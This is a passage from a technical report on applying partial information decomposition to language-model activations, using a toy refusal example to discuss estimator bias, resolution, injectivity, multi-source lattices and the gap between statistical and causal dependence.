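1. Randomly reorder the behaviour labels, so that the activations carry no information about them.
2. For each prompt, toss a fair coin and shift source A up or down along a chosen direction.
3. Shift source B along a direction of its own, with the same sign as A's shift if the label is "refuse" and the opposite sign if it is "comply".

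Each source's shift is equally likely to go in either direction for both labels, so neither source alone gives any information about the label. If the shifts are large enough to read without error, the two sources together determine the label, so the true synergy equals the entropy of the labels and the other three parts are zero. To plant less synergy, we can follow the rule in step 3 on a random 80% of prompts and break it on the rest. With equal numbers of refusals and compliances, this plants 0.28 bits.

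The test preserves the number of prompts, the number of refusals, the dimensions of the sources and most of the geometry of the activations. Shifting both sources according to the label would plant redundancy instead, and shifting only one would plant unique information. Lorenz and colleagues tested their corrections on simulated data with known parts for the same reason, but planting the information in real activations also tests the estimator on any irregularities in their distribution.

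The size of the shift matters, so a researcher should try several sizes, including some comparable to the differences between refused and accepted prompts in the original data. If the estimator recovers only 0.1 bits when one bit of synergy was planted, an estimate near zero for the real behaviour gives almost no evidence about whether synergy is present. Multiplying the real estimate by ten wouldn't correct it, because the fraction the estimator misses depends on the shape of the relationship, which may differ between the planted and real cases.

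## What the numbers mean when activations are computed without noise

A network normally computes its activations deterministically, so the same prompt always gives the same values. If no two prompts in a study share a value of activation A, then A alone identifies the prompt and therefore any behaviour the prompt determines. We can then calculate the decomposition correctly and still learn nothing about how the model combines its activations. Collecting more prompts doesn't solve this problem.

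Suppose we have 1,000 prompts for the model that refuses only when A and B are both positive. It refuses exactly 250 of them, and A and B each take 1,000 different values. We treat these prompts as the entire population. Only one prompt has any given value of A, so once we know A, the probability of refusal is either 0 or 1. A therefore provides the full surprise of each outcome, 2 bits for refusal and 0.415 bits for compliance. B provides the same amounts, and so does the pair:

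R = 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415 = 0.811 bits

U_A = U_B = 0.811 − 0.811 = 0 bits

S = 0.811 − 0.811 − 0.811 + 0.811 = 0 bits

If we keep only the signs of the activations, we get the earlier split again, with 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. Both calculations use the same model and prompts. Between these extremes, the split changes gradually as we keep more detail. The table below shows average results when we sort each activation into bins that hold equal numbers of prompts and never mix positive and negative values. Unique information is zero in every row, apart from small chance differences between A and B.

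| Prompts in each bin | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (signs only) | 0.311 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 1 (exact values) | 0.811 | 0 |

Every row is correct for these 1,000 prompts, but the rise in redundancy is a finite-sample bias if the aim is to generalise to new prompts.

Every definition without negative parts gives pure redundancy here, not just I_min. When B alone carries as much information as the pair, A adds nothing once B is known, so A's unique information and the synergy must sum to zero. *Shannon observables* (Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) proposes two averages that don't depend on the definition. The first is the number of sources that can each provide a typical piece of information alone, and the second is the number whose individual loss would destroy it. For exact values these are 2 and 0, the same as for two copies of the behaviour.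 For signs they are 0.77 and 1.23.

The nearest-neighbour estimator would give roughly the 0.311 and 0.5 split for these prompts, because it uses each prompt's nearest neighbours. With k = 5, the box around a typical refusal is about 0.07 wide, compared with 0.13 for 300 prompts, and the estimate describes how refusals and compliances cluster at that scale. If the split stays about the same over a wide range of scales, it reflects a broad pattern in the activations. Otherwise, it is hard to interpret without the resolution at which we measured it.

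### When the argument fails

An activation can be only partly informative even in a deterministic model. In the original version of the refusal example, A and B vary continuously and independently, so each value of A occurs with infinitely many values of B. Even if we know a positive A exactly, refusal and compliance remain equally likely. The split of 0.311 and 0.5 bits is therefore correct without any noise or rounding.

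The same can happen whenever a network computes a single number from many continuous inputs, such as the pixels of an image, since inputs that lead to different behaviours can share that number. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) explains that a layer's information about a continuous input is infinite for many common networks, but its information about a class is finite and can be estimated. But a language model with a maximum prompt length has only finitely many possible prompts. A smooth density can approximate the distribution of its activations only at scales coarser than the gaps between the activations that different prompts produce.

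The argument also fails when prompts share values. If a neuron outputs exactly zero on half the prompts, its activation can't be used to tell those prompts apart. Limited precision also causes shared values. A 16-bit activation has at most 65,536 possible values, so among 100,000 prompts, some must have the same one.

If the model samples its responses at random, the prompt no longer determines the behaviour. Suppose the model refuses half the time on half of the prompts and never on the rest. An activation that identifies the prompt then carries 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits about the behaviour, less than the full entropy of 0.811 bits. All of this information is redundant if another activation also identifies the prompt. With only one response per prompt, the data wouldn't show the randomness and the estimate would be 0.811 bits again, so a researcher needs several responses to each prompt.

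### Does every prompt have its own activations?

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for standard language models, the function from a prompt to the activation vector at its last position is almost always injective.

The proof starts with two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the model's parameters. This function is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that randomly chosen parameters have zero probability of landing in. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing parameters that give the two prompts different vectors. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length,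 so randomly chosen parameters give all of them different vectors with probability one. They also show that any finite number of ordinary training steps has zero probability of moving the parameters to values where two prompts share a vector.

They then compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no two prompts with the same vector. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.62, far above their collision threshold of 0.000001. Their algorithm also recovered the exact text of 100 prompts from GPT-2 Small's vectors at every position, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

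These results concern whole vectors, which have 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B. The proof should extend to single activations in exact arithmetic, because each entry of an analytic vector is analytic. In practice, 16-bit storage makes it likely that some different inputs share the same value of a single activation, but not that they share a whole vector. The problem is therefore most serious when each source is an entire layer or a large group of neurons.

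Rounding each entry may not help much. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, gives a condition under which rounding cannot merge any prompts. If the closest two vectors are a distance m apart, have d entries, and we round each entry to multiples of δ, no vector moves by more than √d × δ/2. The vectors must stay distinct if that is less than m/2, or

δ < m/√d.

For 4,096 entries, this means steps smaller than m/64. Coarser steps may or may not cause collisions. When von Strauss rounded Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations to 8 bits, no prompts in the sample collided. With 4 bits, which allow about 16 levels per activation, 1,713 pairs collided, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions with 4-bit numbers, but they rounded the model's weights and left the activations at higher precision.

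*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model training as lossy compression. This is compatible with a proof that nothing is lost, because the two claims apply at different resolutions. Its method compares the direction of each activation vector with a set of random reference directions and records roughly which ones it is closest to. Two vectors that point in nearly the same direction then count as nearly the same, even if exact arithmetic could distinguish them. Conklin and colleagues also mostly measure information about individual tokens, the short pieces of text a model processes, rather than about entire prompts.

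### The information-plane dispute

Researchers argued about resolution for years before most of them applied partial information decomposition to neural networks. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby plotted each layer's information about the input against its information about the correct label, on a graph they called the information plane, and followed these points through training. Their small network had 4,096 possible inputs, and they sorted each activation into 30 bins. The layers first fitted the labels, then appeared to discard information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby suggested that this was why networks generalise well.

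Andrew Saxe and colleagues disputed this in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018). The original network used tanh neurons, whose outputs level off at −1 and 1. Saxe's group found no later loss of information with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and have no upper limit. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics had estimated mutual information incorrectly.

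Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that the true value in the original experiment could not have changed. Each input had its own activations, so every hidden layer always carried the full 12 bits about which of the 4,096 inputs the network had received. The binned estimates fell because activations for inputs of the same class really did cluster together, which put them in the same bins.

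Later work removed the measurement error by studying networks with few activation levels, but the results still varied. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, found compression in the last hidden layer of a tanh network but in no hidden layer of a ReLU network trained on the same task. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, trained 375 networks with binary activations and found that late compression was common but not consistently associated with better generalisation.

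A partial information decomposition can be misleading in the same way. If training shrinks all of a layer's activations while the bin size stays fixed, the effect is the same as using larger bins. Synergy could then rise or fall even if the activations' relative positions stayed the same.

### Choosing what detail to ignore

One solution is to build the rounding into the network. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, trained and analysed networks whose neurons had only four or eight activation levels. Later layers received only the rounded values, so the analysis discarded no detail that the network used. The decomposition is exact for the rounded network, but a network trained at full precision might solve the same task differently. Lorenzen and colleagues found that networks with 4-bit activations fitted the data less well.

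Rounding also does not make wide sources manageable. Lorenzen and colleagues found that wider networks still carried the maximum possible information with 8-bit activations. Nothnagel and Geiger calculated that 10,000 samples are enough for only about 10 neurons, even with one bit per neuron. In much wider layers, every sample has its own activation pattern, so the estimated entropy is log₂ of the number of samples.

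Binning an ordinary network's activations after they are computed doesn't change the network, so its later layers still receive the details that the bins discard. The measured information then depends on bins the network doesn't use. Lorenzen and colleagues repeated the early information-plane experiments with 30, 100 and 256 bins and got noticeably different results for the same networks. With 30 bins, some later ReLU layers appeared to contain more information about the label than the earlier layers they were computed from, which is impossible.

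A researcher can also learn the bins from data. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a trained compressor to replace groups of activation vectors with discrete codes, which are meant to drop small variations that don't matter for planning. The codes are easier to handle than the vectors, but the decomposition then depends on what the compressor learned to keep. If the codes omit a small difference that determines refusal, the information about refusal will be missing from every part of the decomposition.

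Adding noise also blurs activations. Goldfeld and colleagues added noise to the output of every hidden neuron, during both training and use. When recognising handwritten digits, the network made about 50 errors without noise and 51 with a noise level of 0.1, but 2,200 with a level of 0.5. If a network works equally well with noise of 0.1, it doesn't depend on finer differences between activations, which gives a reason for choosing a particular resolution.

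*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts this approach with adding noise only when measuring. This measurement noise has much the same effect as binning, with the amount of noise playing the role of bin size. In the refusal example, suppose the model uses the true signs of A and B, but measurement noise independently flips each recorded sign on 10% of prompts. Redundancy falls from 0.311 to 0.172 bits, and synergy falls from 0.5 to 0.226 bits. Synergy falls by a larger proportion because it depends on both signs being recorded correctly.

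We can also leave the activations unblurred and restrict the type of classifier that uses them, for example to logistic regression. We then measure how well it predicts the behaviour on new prompts when given A, B or both. A lookup table could match every exact value of A to the correct behaviour on the original 1,000 prompts, but it would be useless for new ones. A classifier that compares A with a threshold would learn to use the sign of A, which also predicts the behaviour on new prompts.

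*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) gives a related reason for such limits. It proves that, under mild conditions including injectivity, a sufficiently flexible mapping can make any algorithm appear to match any network. In its experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights. It suggests using linear mappings when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant features linearly.

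A limited classifier can also miss real synergy. When a model refuses exactly when the signs of A and B agree, there is one bit of synergy, but a logistic regression on A and B finds none of it because its best prediction is a refusal probability of one half for every input. A small neural network could learn the rule. An estimate of zero synergy from a linear classifier therefore shows only that this kind of classifier gains nothing from combining the activations.

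For an existing language model, it is probably most informative to estimate the split at several resolutions and compare those resolutions with the amount of noise the model can tolerate. If noise of a given size in A and B leaves the responses unchanged, details finer than that noise are unlikely to matter for that behaviour. This test is less reliable for large groups of activations, because many small disturbances can add up.

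### The correct label or the model's own output

Many information-plane studies, and the decompositions by Ehrlich and colleagues, use the correct label as the target, while this report's examples use the model's behaviour. The two targets can give completely different decompositions of the same activations.

Suppose a request is harmful exactly when A and B are both positive, but the model refuses exactly when A is positive. It then refuses every harmful request and an equal number of harmless ones. If we record only the signs of A and B, they provide 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy about whether a request is harmful. They provide 1 bit about whether the model refuses, all of it unique to A. Whether a request is harmful can be determined from A and B together, but the model's refusal depends only on A.

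Refusal does not depend on both activations, though a researcher might infer that it does from the half bit of synergy about harmfulness. The harmfulness label is still the right target for testing whether the model has the information it needs to refuse correctly. Here it does, so the needless refusals come from how the model uses its activations.

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, combine the two targets. They measure how much information a network's input features provide together beyond what they provide separately, but give more weight to pairs of outputs and labels that occur together more often than chance would predict. They add this weighting because a network can combine features in many ways that are irrelevant to its task. The weighting suits studies of how networks learn to give correct answers, but it would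 be a poor choice for studying mistaken refusals because it gives less weight to cases where the output and the label disagree.

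## Wide layers and more than two sources

Most examples so far have used two activations, each a single number, but one layer of a language model can hold thousands. A researcher could cover the whole layer by dividing it into two sources with thousands of dimensions each, but the mutual informations are then hard to estimate. Treating every activation as a separate source is difficult even when every probability is known, because the number of parts in the decomposition grows extremely fast with the number of sources.

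### An atom that needs three sources

Suppose a model refuses exactly when the signs of A and B agree, and a third activation, C, is positive when they agree and negative when they differ. If A and B are the only sources, they provide one bit of synergy about the refusal. Once we include C, the same bit is available from C alone or from A and B together, but not from A alone or B alone. No part of a two-source decomposition describes this, because the bit is neither synergy, since C alone provides it, nor unique to C, since A and B together also provide it.

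Williams and Beer label each part, or atom, with the smallest sets of sources that provide it. The atom here is {C}{AB}. For two sources, the redundancy is {A}{B}, the unique parts are {A} and {B}, and the synergy is {AB}. No set in a label may contain another, because anything A provides alone is also available from A and B together.

With three sources there are 18 atoms:

| Who provides the information | Example | Atoms |
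|---|---|---|
| Each of the three sources alone | {A}{B}{C} | 1 |
| Each of two sources alone, but not the third | {A}{B} | 3 |
| One source alone, or the other two together | {C}{AB} | 3 |
| One source alone, and nothing without it | {C} | 3 |
| Only combinations of two or three sources | {AB}{AC} | 8 |

To calculate an atom with I_min, we find the redundancy of the sets in its label by the same rule as for two sources, then subtract every other atom included in that redundancy. For {C}{AB}, each set provides 1 bit about refusal and 1 bit about compliance, so the redundancy is 1 bit. The atoms to subtract are {A}{C}, {B}{C} and {A}{B}{C}, since anything A and C each provide alone is also available from C alone and from A and B together. All three are zero here, so {C}{AB} is 1 bit. The ordering that determines which atoms to subtract is called the redundancy lattice.

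The lattice soon becomes too large to use. Ehrlich and colleagues considered a full decomposition of more than five sources infeasible in practice.

| Sources | Atoms | Mutual informations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 |
| 4 | 166 | 15 |
| 5 | 7,579 | 31 |
| 6 | over 7.8 million | 63 |

*Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) argues that the lattice is also inconsistent for three or more sources, because the atoms can add up to more than the total information. This can't happen with I_min, which finds each atom by subtracting the ones below it, so the atoms always add up to the total. The drawback is that I_min sometimes counts different information as the same, as it did for the four drinks.

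### Merging atoms by type

Barà and colleagues reduce the 18 atoms to five numbers: one redundancy, one synergy and one unique part for each source. Redundancy combines the four atoms that at least two sources each provide on their own. Synergy combines the eight atoms that no single source provides. Each source's unique part combines two atoms, which for C are {C} and {C}{AB}.

The terms "unique", "redundant" and "synergistic" now mean something different. In the example above, the merged decomposition gives C one bit of unique information, although we could remove C and lose nothing. "Redundant" information may be missing from one of the three sources. "Synergistic" information includes the atom {AB}{AC}{BC}, which is available from any two sources but not from one alone, so it survives the loss of any one source.

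With I_min, we can calculate the merged parts without the lattice. For each outcome, we rank the sources by their specific information. The second-largest value is the redundancy, and the gap between the largest and second-largest is unique to the top source. Whatever all the sources together provide beyond the largest value is synergy. This works because I_min compares only amounts, so for each outcome, the information that at least one source provides alone totals the largest value, and the information that at least two sources each provide alone totals the second-largest.

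For example, suppose a model refuses only when three independent activations are all positive, and each is positive half the time. The model then refuses one prompt in eight. Each activation provides 1 bit about refusal and 0.015 bits about compliance, so the largest and second-largest values are equal for each outcome and there is no unique information. Redundancy is 0.138 bits, and the remaining 0.406 of the 0.544 bits are synergy.

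For 100 sources, this method requires 101 values of specific information per outcome. But one of these is for all 100 sources together, so a nearest-neighbour estimate would still have to measure distances in 100 dimensions.

### Grouping units and sampling subsets

A researcher can also reduce the number of sources by treating several activations as one source. This hides any interaction within a group. If A and B are in the same group, the information in their sign agreement belongs to that group alone, and no synergy between A and B appears. The result depends on how the researcher forms the groups. Groups based on the network's structure, such as the outputs of separate attention heads, at least have a clear meaning. Grouping also makes the information harder to estimate because each source is wider.

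Another common shortcut is to decompose the information from a few activations and ignore the rest. This can make synergy look larger or smaller than it is. If we had left out C in the example above, we would have concluded that the behaviour could be predicted only from A and B together. If a model instead refuses when an odd number of three activations are positive, every pair carries zero information about refusal, although the three together determine it.

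*Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* gives a more realistic example, a simulated energy system for a research site. The target was the power flowing to or from the electricity grid, and the sources were air temperature and wind speed. With 100,000 samples, the estimated synergy was 1.363 bits, more than half of the total. Adding time of day as a third source showed that 1.053 of those bits were available from time of day alone. Nearly all the rest was available from any two of the three sources. The estimate for information available only from temperature and wind together was 0.000 bits.

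In a neural network, the omitted source could be any of thousands of activations. A layer of 4,096 has about 8.4 million pairs, so 10,000 random pairs would cover 0.12% of them. Even measuring every pair can give an ambiguous result. Tycho Tax and colleagues used I_min on random pairs of neurons in restricted Boltzmann machines, an early kind of generative network. Unique information grew during training, which they interpreted as neurons becoming specialised. Gutknecht and colleagues point out that the layer might instead contain groups of neurons that each encode a different feature many times over. Two neurons from different groups could then each have a lot of unique information relative to the other, even though other neurons in the layer duplicate everything they encode.

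A researcher who finds a synergistic pair can check whether a third source already provides the same information. They could train one classifier on the whole layer and another on the layer without the pair, then compare how well they predict the behaviour. If both do equally well, the synergy between the two activations may be real, but the rest of the layer already provides that information.

### How many neurons must we look at?

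In 2023, Ehrlich and colleagues proposed summarising the lattice by a single number, representational complexity. For each atom, they take the size of the smallest set of sources that provides it, written m. The atom {C}{AB} has m = 1 and {AB}{AC} has m = 2. Representational complexity is the average of m, weighted by the information in each atom:

C = Σ m(α) Π(α) / I(all sources; T),

where Π(α) is the information in atom α. If single sources provide everything, C is 1. If all the information requires every source, C equals the number of sources. For the model that refuses only when A and B are both positive, I_min gives 0.311 bits with m = 1 and 0.5 bits with m = 2, so C is 1.311/0.811 = 1.62.

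Ehrlich and colleagues used shared exclusions instead of I_min, so atoms could be negative. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, limiting each neuron to eight activation levels. Three successive layers had only five neurons each, which made it possible to fully decompose their information about the correct digit. Across 20 runs with different starting weights, the average complexity fell during training and from each of these layers to the next.

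Ten runs of a larger network trained to classify photographs showed a similar pattern. Complexity stayed level for about the first 10 passes through the training data and then fell towards 1. When the digit network had to give its answer as a binary code, complexity rose briefly before falling below the output code's value of 1.46.

These results suggest that training made label information easier to read from single neurons. But the pattern across layers depends on the measure. An alternative measure by Kyle Reing and colleagues, based only on ordinary entropies, fell only early in training and did not decrease from layer to layer. The networks were also tiny by current standards.

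For a wider layer of 10 neurons, Ehrlich and colleagues tried both shortcuts. Complexity fell during training in random samples of five neurons, but the results varied widely, and they showed that a sample gives no bound on the complexity of the whole layer. With groups, they proved that if each contains d neurons,

C of the groups ≤ C of the neurons ≤ d × C of the groups.

For pairs of neurons, this narrows the true complexity to within a factor of two. But if we divide 4,000 neurons into five groups of 800 and measure a complexity of 1.5, the true value could be anywhere from 1.5 to 1,200.

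### Two averages that avoid the lattice

The two averages that Gutknecht and colleagues proposed avoid this problem. They are Shannon observables, meaning that ordinary mutual informations determine them exactly. The average degree of redundancy is

r̄ = Σ I(Xᵢ;T) / I(all sources; T),

and the average degree of vulnerability is

v̄ = Σ I(Xᵢ;T | all other sources) / I(all sources; T).

The sums run over the sources. If an atom is available from three single sources, it is part of three of the mutual informations I(Xᵢ;T), so the first sum counts it three times. Dividing by the total gives the average number of single sources that provide a piece of information. The second sum counts an atom once for each source whose loss would make it unavailable. Both results require only that the atoms add up to the mutual informations.

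For n sources, this requires only 2n + 1 mutual information values: one for each source, one for each set that leaves out a single source, and one for all the sources together. The averages also distinguish cases that look the same when sources are merged. In the sign-agreement example with C, r̄ is 1 because only C provides the bit on its own, and v̄ is 0 because no source is essential. If A and B were irrelevant and C alone determined refusal, both averages would be 1.

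We can no longer tell which kinds of information make up an average. Suppose a model picks one of the four drinks, choosing tea when the signs of A and B agree and coffee when they differ, while C and D are copies of a sign that determines whether the drink is hot or iced. The bit for the type of drink is then purely synergistic, and the bit for its temperature is purely redundant. Both averages are 1, as they would be if one activation encoded the type of drink and another its temperature. Calculating the averages for each pair separately would reveal the difference, since A and B give r̄ = 0 and v̄ = 2 while C and D give r̄ = 2 and v̄ = 0, but a researcher would have to know or guess which activations belong together.

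If no atom is negative, an average r̄ below 1 means that some of the information is unavailable from any single source, and an r̄ below 0.5 means that this is true of most of it.

Gutknecht and colleagues repeated the digit experiment with 10 runs, again using layers of five neurons with eight activation levels. In every run, vulnerability fell during training, and the two deeper layers ended with more redundancy than the first. Many neurons came to provide the same information, which representational complexity cannot show because a value near 1 could also mean that each piece of information is in one irreplaceable neuron. When the researchers randomly silenced one neuron in a layer at each training step, that layer's vulnerability fell about a hundredfold, with almost no effect on accuracy.

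They also set each neuron's activation to zero in the normally trained networks. Zeroing neurons that contributed more to vulnerability tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Low vulnerability doesn't guarantee that a neuron is dispensable, because even if its information survives elsewhere in the layer, later layers may not be able to use it there.

The largest test had up to 2,048 sources, in a network that compressed and rebuilt photographs of faces. With a middle layer of 128 neurons, vulnerability was close to zero in every layer throughout training. This result is weaker than it sounds because the target was the image itself and the calculation covered only the training images. If every image still has a unique pattern of activations after we remove one neuron, vulnerability must be zero, regardless of how the network uses its neurons.

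The number of quantities to estimate grows slowly with the number of sources, but each can still be hard to estimate. Vulnerability depends on small differences between estimates for nearly identical sets of sources. With 100 sources, if every difference were off by 0.01 bits in the same direction, the sum would be off by 1 bit.

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Partial Information Decomposition for Data Interpretability and Feature Selection*, also avoid the full lattice by giving each feature three numbers: its mutual information with the target, its contribution to synergy, and how much of its information is redundant. This makes it easier to see which features matter, but three numbers can't show every combination of features that provides the same information.

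### Reducing a vector to a few numbers

If each source is a vector with thousands of entries, we can summarise it before estimating anything. A summary cannot carry more information about the behaviour than the full vector, but summarising can increase synergy. Suppose a model refuses when the sign of A's first entry agrees with the sign of B, and A's second entry already records whether they agree. All the information is unique to A. If our summary keeps only A's first entry, we will find one bit of synergy between the summary and B. This is the same mistake as leaving out a source, except that the missing information was in a source we included.

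The simplest summary is the vector's norm, or length, which discards its direction. If A points one way when the model refuses and the opposite way when it complies, but has the same length each time, the norm carries no information about the behaviour. Many language models also rescale vectors before each layer processes them, so a difference in length may have little effect on later computation.

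Another option is to train a linear classifier, or probe, to predict refusal from A, and use its output as the summary. This keeps the direction that best predicts refusal, but can discard the synergy we want to measure. When refusal depends on whether two signs agree, one from each source, a probe trained on one source cannot predict refusal better than chance. The two summaries would then show no synergy, although the original vectors contain a full bit of it. A researcher could instead train the probes to detect separate features, such as whether a request is dangerous and whether it asks for practical instructions, and then decompose the information those features provide about refusal, but this only works if they guess the right features.

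Probes can also overfit. With 300 prompts and 4,096 entries, a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. The researcher should therefore train the probe on different prompts from those used for the decomposition. If the prompts are the same, a shuffle test is misleading unless the researcher retrains the probe for each shuffle.

Learned features don't depend on the behaviour under study. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. It loses whatever it fails to rebuild, which may include a small detail that determines refusal. The list of features can also be longer than the original vector, so the researcher still has to choose a few. Choosing those with the most individual information about refusal would again miss features that matter only in combination.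 Because most features are zero on most prompts, they also create many ties for a nearest-neighbour estimator. Recording only whether each feature is active avoids this problem but discards how strongly it is active.

We can see how much information the summaries lose by comparing classifiers trained on them with classifiers trained on the full vectors. We should do this for A, B and the pair, because summaries that preserve each source's own information may still lose what the sources provide together.

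### Other estimators for a discrete behaviour

Four other approaches might seem suitable for wide or numerous sources, but they rest on different assumptions and calculate different redundancies.

| Method | Main assumption | Redundancy | Suitable for refuse or comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-exclusion neighbours | Density is nearly constant nearby, and the sources have comparable scales | Shared exclusions | Only in outline |
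| Gaussian formulas | Each source is jointly Gaussian with the target | Blackwell | No |
| Normalising flows | Learned transformations make the variables jointly Gaussian | BROJA | No |
| Trained classifiers | The classifiers find all the relevant information | I_min or minimum mutual information | Yes |

The nearest-neighbour estimator for shared exclusions looks for samples that are close in A or B, rather than in both. *A partial information decomposition for discrete and continuous variables* (2021) proves that a version of this measure exists for any number and type of variables. *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* later introduced the practical estimator, which works only for continuous targets. An appendix sketches an extension to discrete targets but does not test it.

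Its results would also be hard to compare with shared exclusions calculated from signs. With continuous sources, the probability of an outcome given "A is a or B is b" becomes an average of the two separate predictions, weighted by the densities of a and b. For the model that refuses only when A and B are both positive, this gives 0.354 bits of redundancy, compared with 0.123 bits from the signs. Each activation carries only 0.311 bits, so both have slightly negative unique information. The redundancy depends on the units of A and B, even with unlimited data. If we multiply A by a very large number, its density becomes tiny, the average is almost entirely B's prediction, and redundancy approaches 0.311 bits.

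Kolchinsky's Gaussian formulas calculate Blackwell redundancy for up to a thousand dimensions or sources. When the target is a single number, this redundancy equals the minimum mutual information. But a choice between refusing and complying is not Gaussian, and the formulas use only means and covariances. If we coded the choice as 1 or 0 and applied them anyway, they would give 0.207 bits of redundancy and 0.293 bits of synergy for the refusal example, instead of 0.311 and 0.5.

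For sign agreement, the Gaussian formulas would give zero for every term. If variables are jointly Gaussian and neither A nor B alone carries information about the target, the pair carries none either, so these formulas can never detect pure synergy of this kind. Kolchinsky extends some of the results to sources that are not Gaussian, but the target must still equal a function of each source plus Gaussian noise, and a yes-or-no behaviour cannot meet that condition.

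One workaround is to replace the behaviour with a continuous target, such as the difference between the model's log-probabilities of refusing and complying. This difference may be closer to Gaussian, but it is a different target, and the entropy of the behaviour no longer limits the result.

Normalising flows are networks that learn invertible transformations. Flow-PID, a method by Zhao and colleagues that Kolchinsky describes, uses them to make the data closer to Gaussian, then estimates the BROJA decomposition. The result is exact if the transformed variables are jointly Gaussian. But no invertible transformation can make a variable with two possible values Gaussian. Adding noise to the labels first would make them continuous, but a joint Gaussian model would again miss the synergy in sign agreement, because A and B remain uninformative on their own as long as we transform A, B and the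 target separately.

Trained classifiers fit a discrete behaviour much more naturally. We train one on A, one on B and one on both, then test them on new prompts. If q(t|a) is the probability that A's classifier gives to the outcome that occurred, A's estimated specific information about refusal is the average of

log₂ [q(refuse|a) / p(refuse)]

over the refused test prompts. For example, if the model refuses a quarter of prompts and the classifier gives a probability of one half on every refused prompt, the estimate is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. We can then apply I_min or minimum mutual information as usual. Kolchinsky also cites estimators by Liang and colleagues that calculate BROJA for high-dimensional data without assuming a Gaussian distribution.

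Apart from sampling error, a classifier's estimate of the information, averaged over all outcomes, cannot exceed the true mutual information, but its estimate for a single outcome can be too high. A classifier that always overestimates the probability of refusal will overstate the information about refusal and understate the information about compliance. This can distort I_min, so it is important to check that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.

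The synergy estimate can also be too high or too low, because it is a difference between the amounts of information that separate classifiers recover, and each classifier may miss some. Suppose the classifiers for A and B each recover only 0.2 of their 0.311 bits in the refusal example, while the joint classifier recovers all 0.811. With minimum mutual information, the synergy estimate would be 0.611 bits instead of 0.5. If only the joint classifier missed information, the estimate would be too low. The classifiers should therefore have similar flexibility, and the researcher should tune each one separately.

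The nearest-neighbour estimator is still reasonable for a few activations and a few hundred prompts, because it doesn't require training. Classifiers are more practical for whole layers, provided that the researcher plants a known amount of synergy in the activations and checks that the joint classifier can detect it.

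## Whether synergy shows that a behaviour depends on activations jointly

A decomposition measures statistical dependence, or how much better we can predict a behaviour once we know certain activations. It does not measure causal dependence, or what the model would do if we changed those activations. The documentation of an interpretability toolkit, Mechanistic Validity's *A08 — Partial Information Decomposition*, infers causal dependence from statistical dependence. It predicts that a behaviour will survive the loss of either of two highly redundant components, but will fail if either of two highly synergistic ones is lost. Three small constructed networks show that both predictions can be wrong.

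### Information that later layers never read

Suppose activations A and B are exact copies, positive when the model refuses and negative when it complies, but later layers use only A. The decomposition gives 1 bit of redundancy, as for any two copies. Ablating B does not change the model's behaviour, but if we ablate A by forcing it to be negative, the model never refuses, even though B still carries the full bit.

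*Mechanistic Validity* suggests that when ablating a component has no effect, the decomposition can show whether the component is irrelevant or another component carries the same information. Both are true of B. A new classifier could predict refusal perfectly from B, but the model does not use it. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between what a new model could learn from a feature and what the deployed model relies on.

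Now suppose the model refuses whenever a third activation, C, is positive. B's sign depends on something irrelevant, such as whether the prompt has an even number of words. A's sign matches B's if the model will refuse and differs if it will comply. Neither sign alone carries any information about refusal, but we can predict refusal exactly from both, so A and B have 1 bit of synergy about it. But no later layer uses A or B, so we can set them to any values without changing the model's behaviour.

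Adding C to the decomposition doesn't show whether the model computes its refusal from C or directly from A and B. The bit then belongs to the atom {C}{AB}, because it is available from C alone or from A and B together. The atom would be the same if the model computed its refusal directly from A and B, and C were an unused by-product.

Two activations can predict a behaviour without helping to cause it, because every activation depends on the same prompt. Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, argues that a causal decomposition must therefore use interventions. For an isolated logic gate with independent inputs, setting an input to a value gives the same output probabilities as observing that value. These probabilities can differ in a transformer, where activations share a prompt and information can bypass any single component.

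One remedy is to overwrite A and B with independent random signs, record what the model does, and decompose the information the signs carry about that behaviour. For the unread copy, this would give 1 bit unique to A. For the encrypted decision and its key, all four parts would be zero. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) takes this approach and states that redundancy is always zero once the sources are independent. That depends on how redundancy is defined, because I_min and BROJA both give nonzero redundancy for independent sources when a model refuses only if A and B are both positive.

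### Both conditions or either one

A third problem remains even with randomised interventions. We can see it by comparing the model that refuses only when A and B are both positive with one that refuses when either is positive. In both models, A and B are independent and each is positive half the time.

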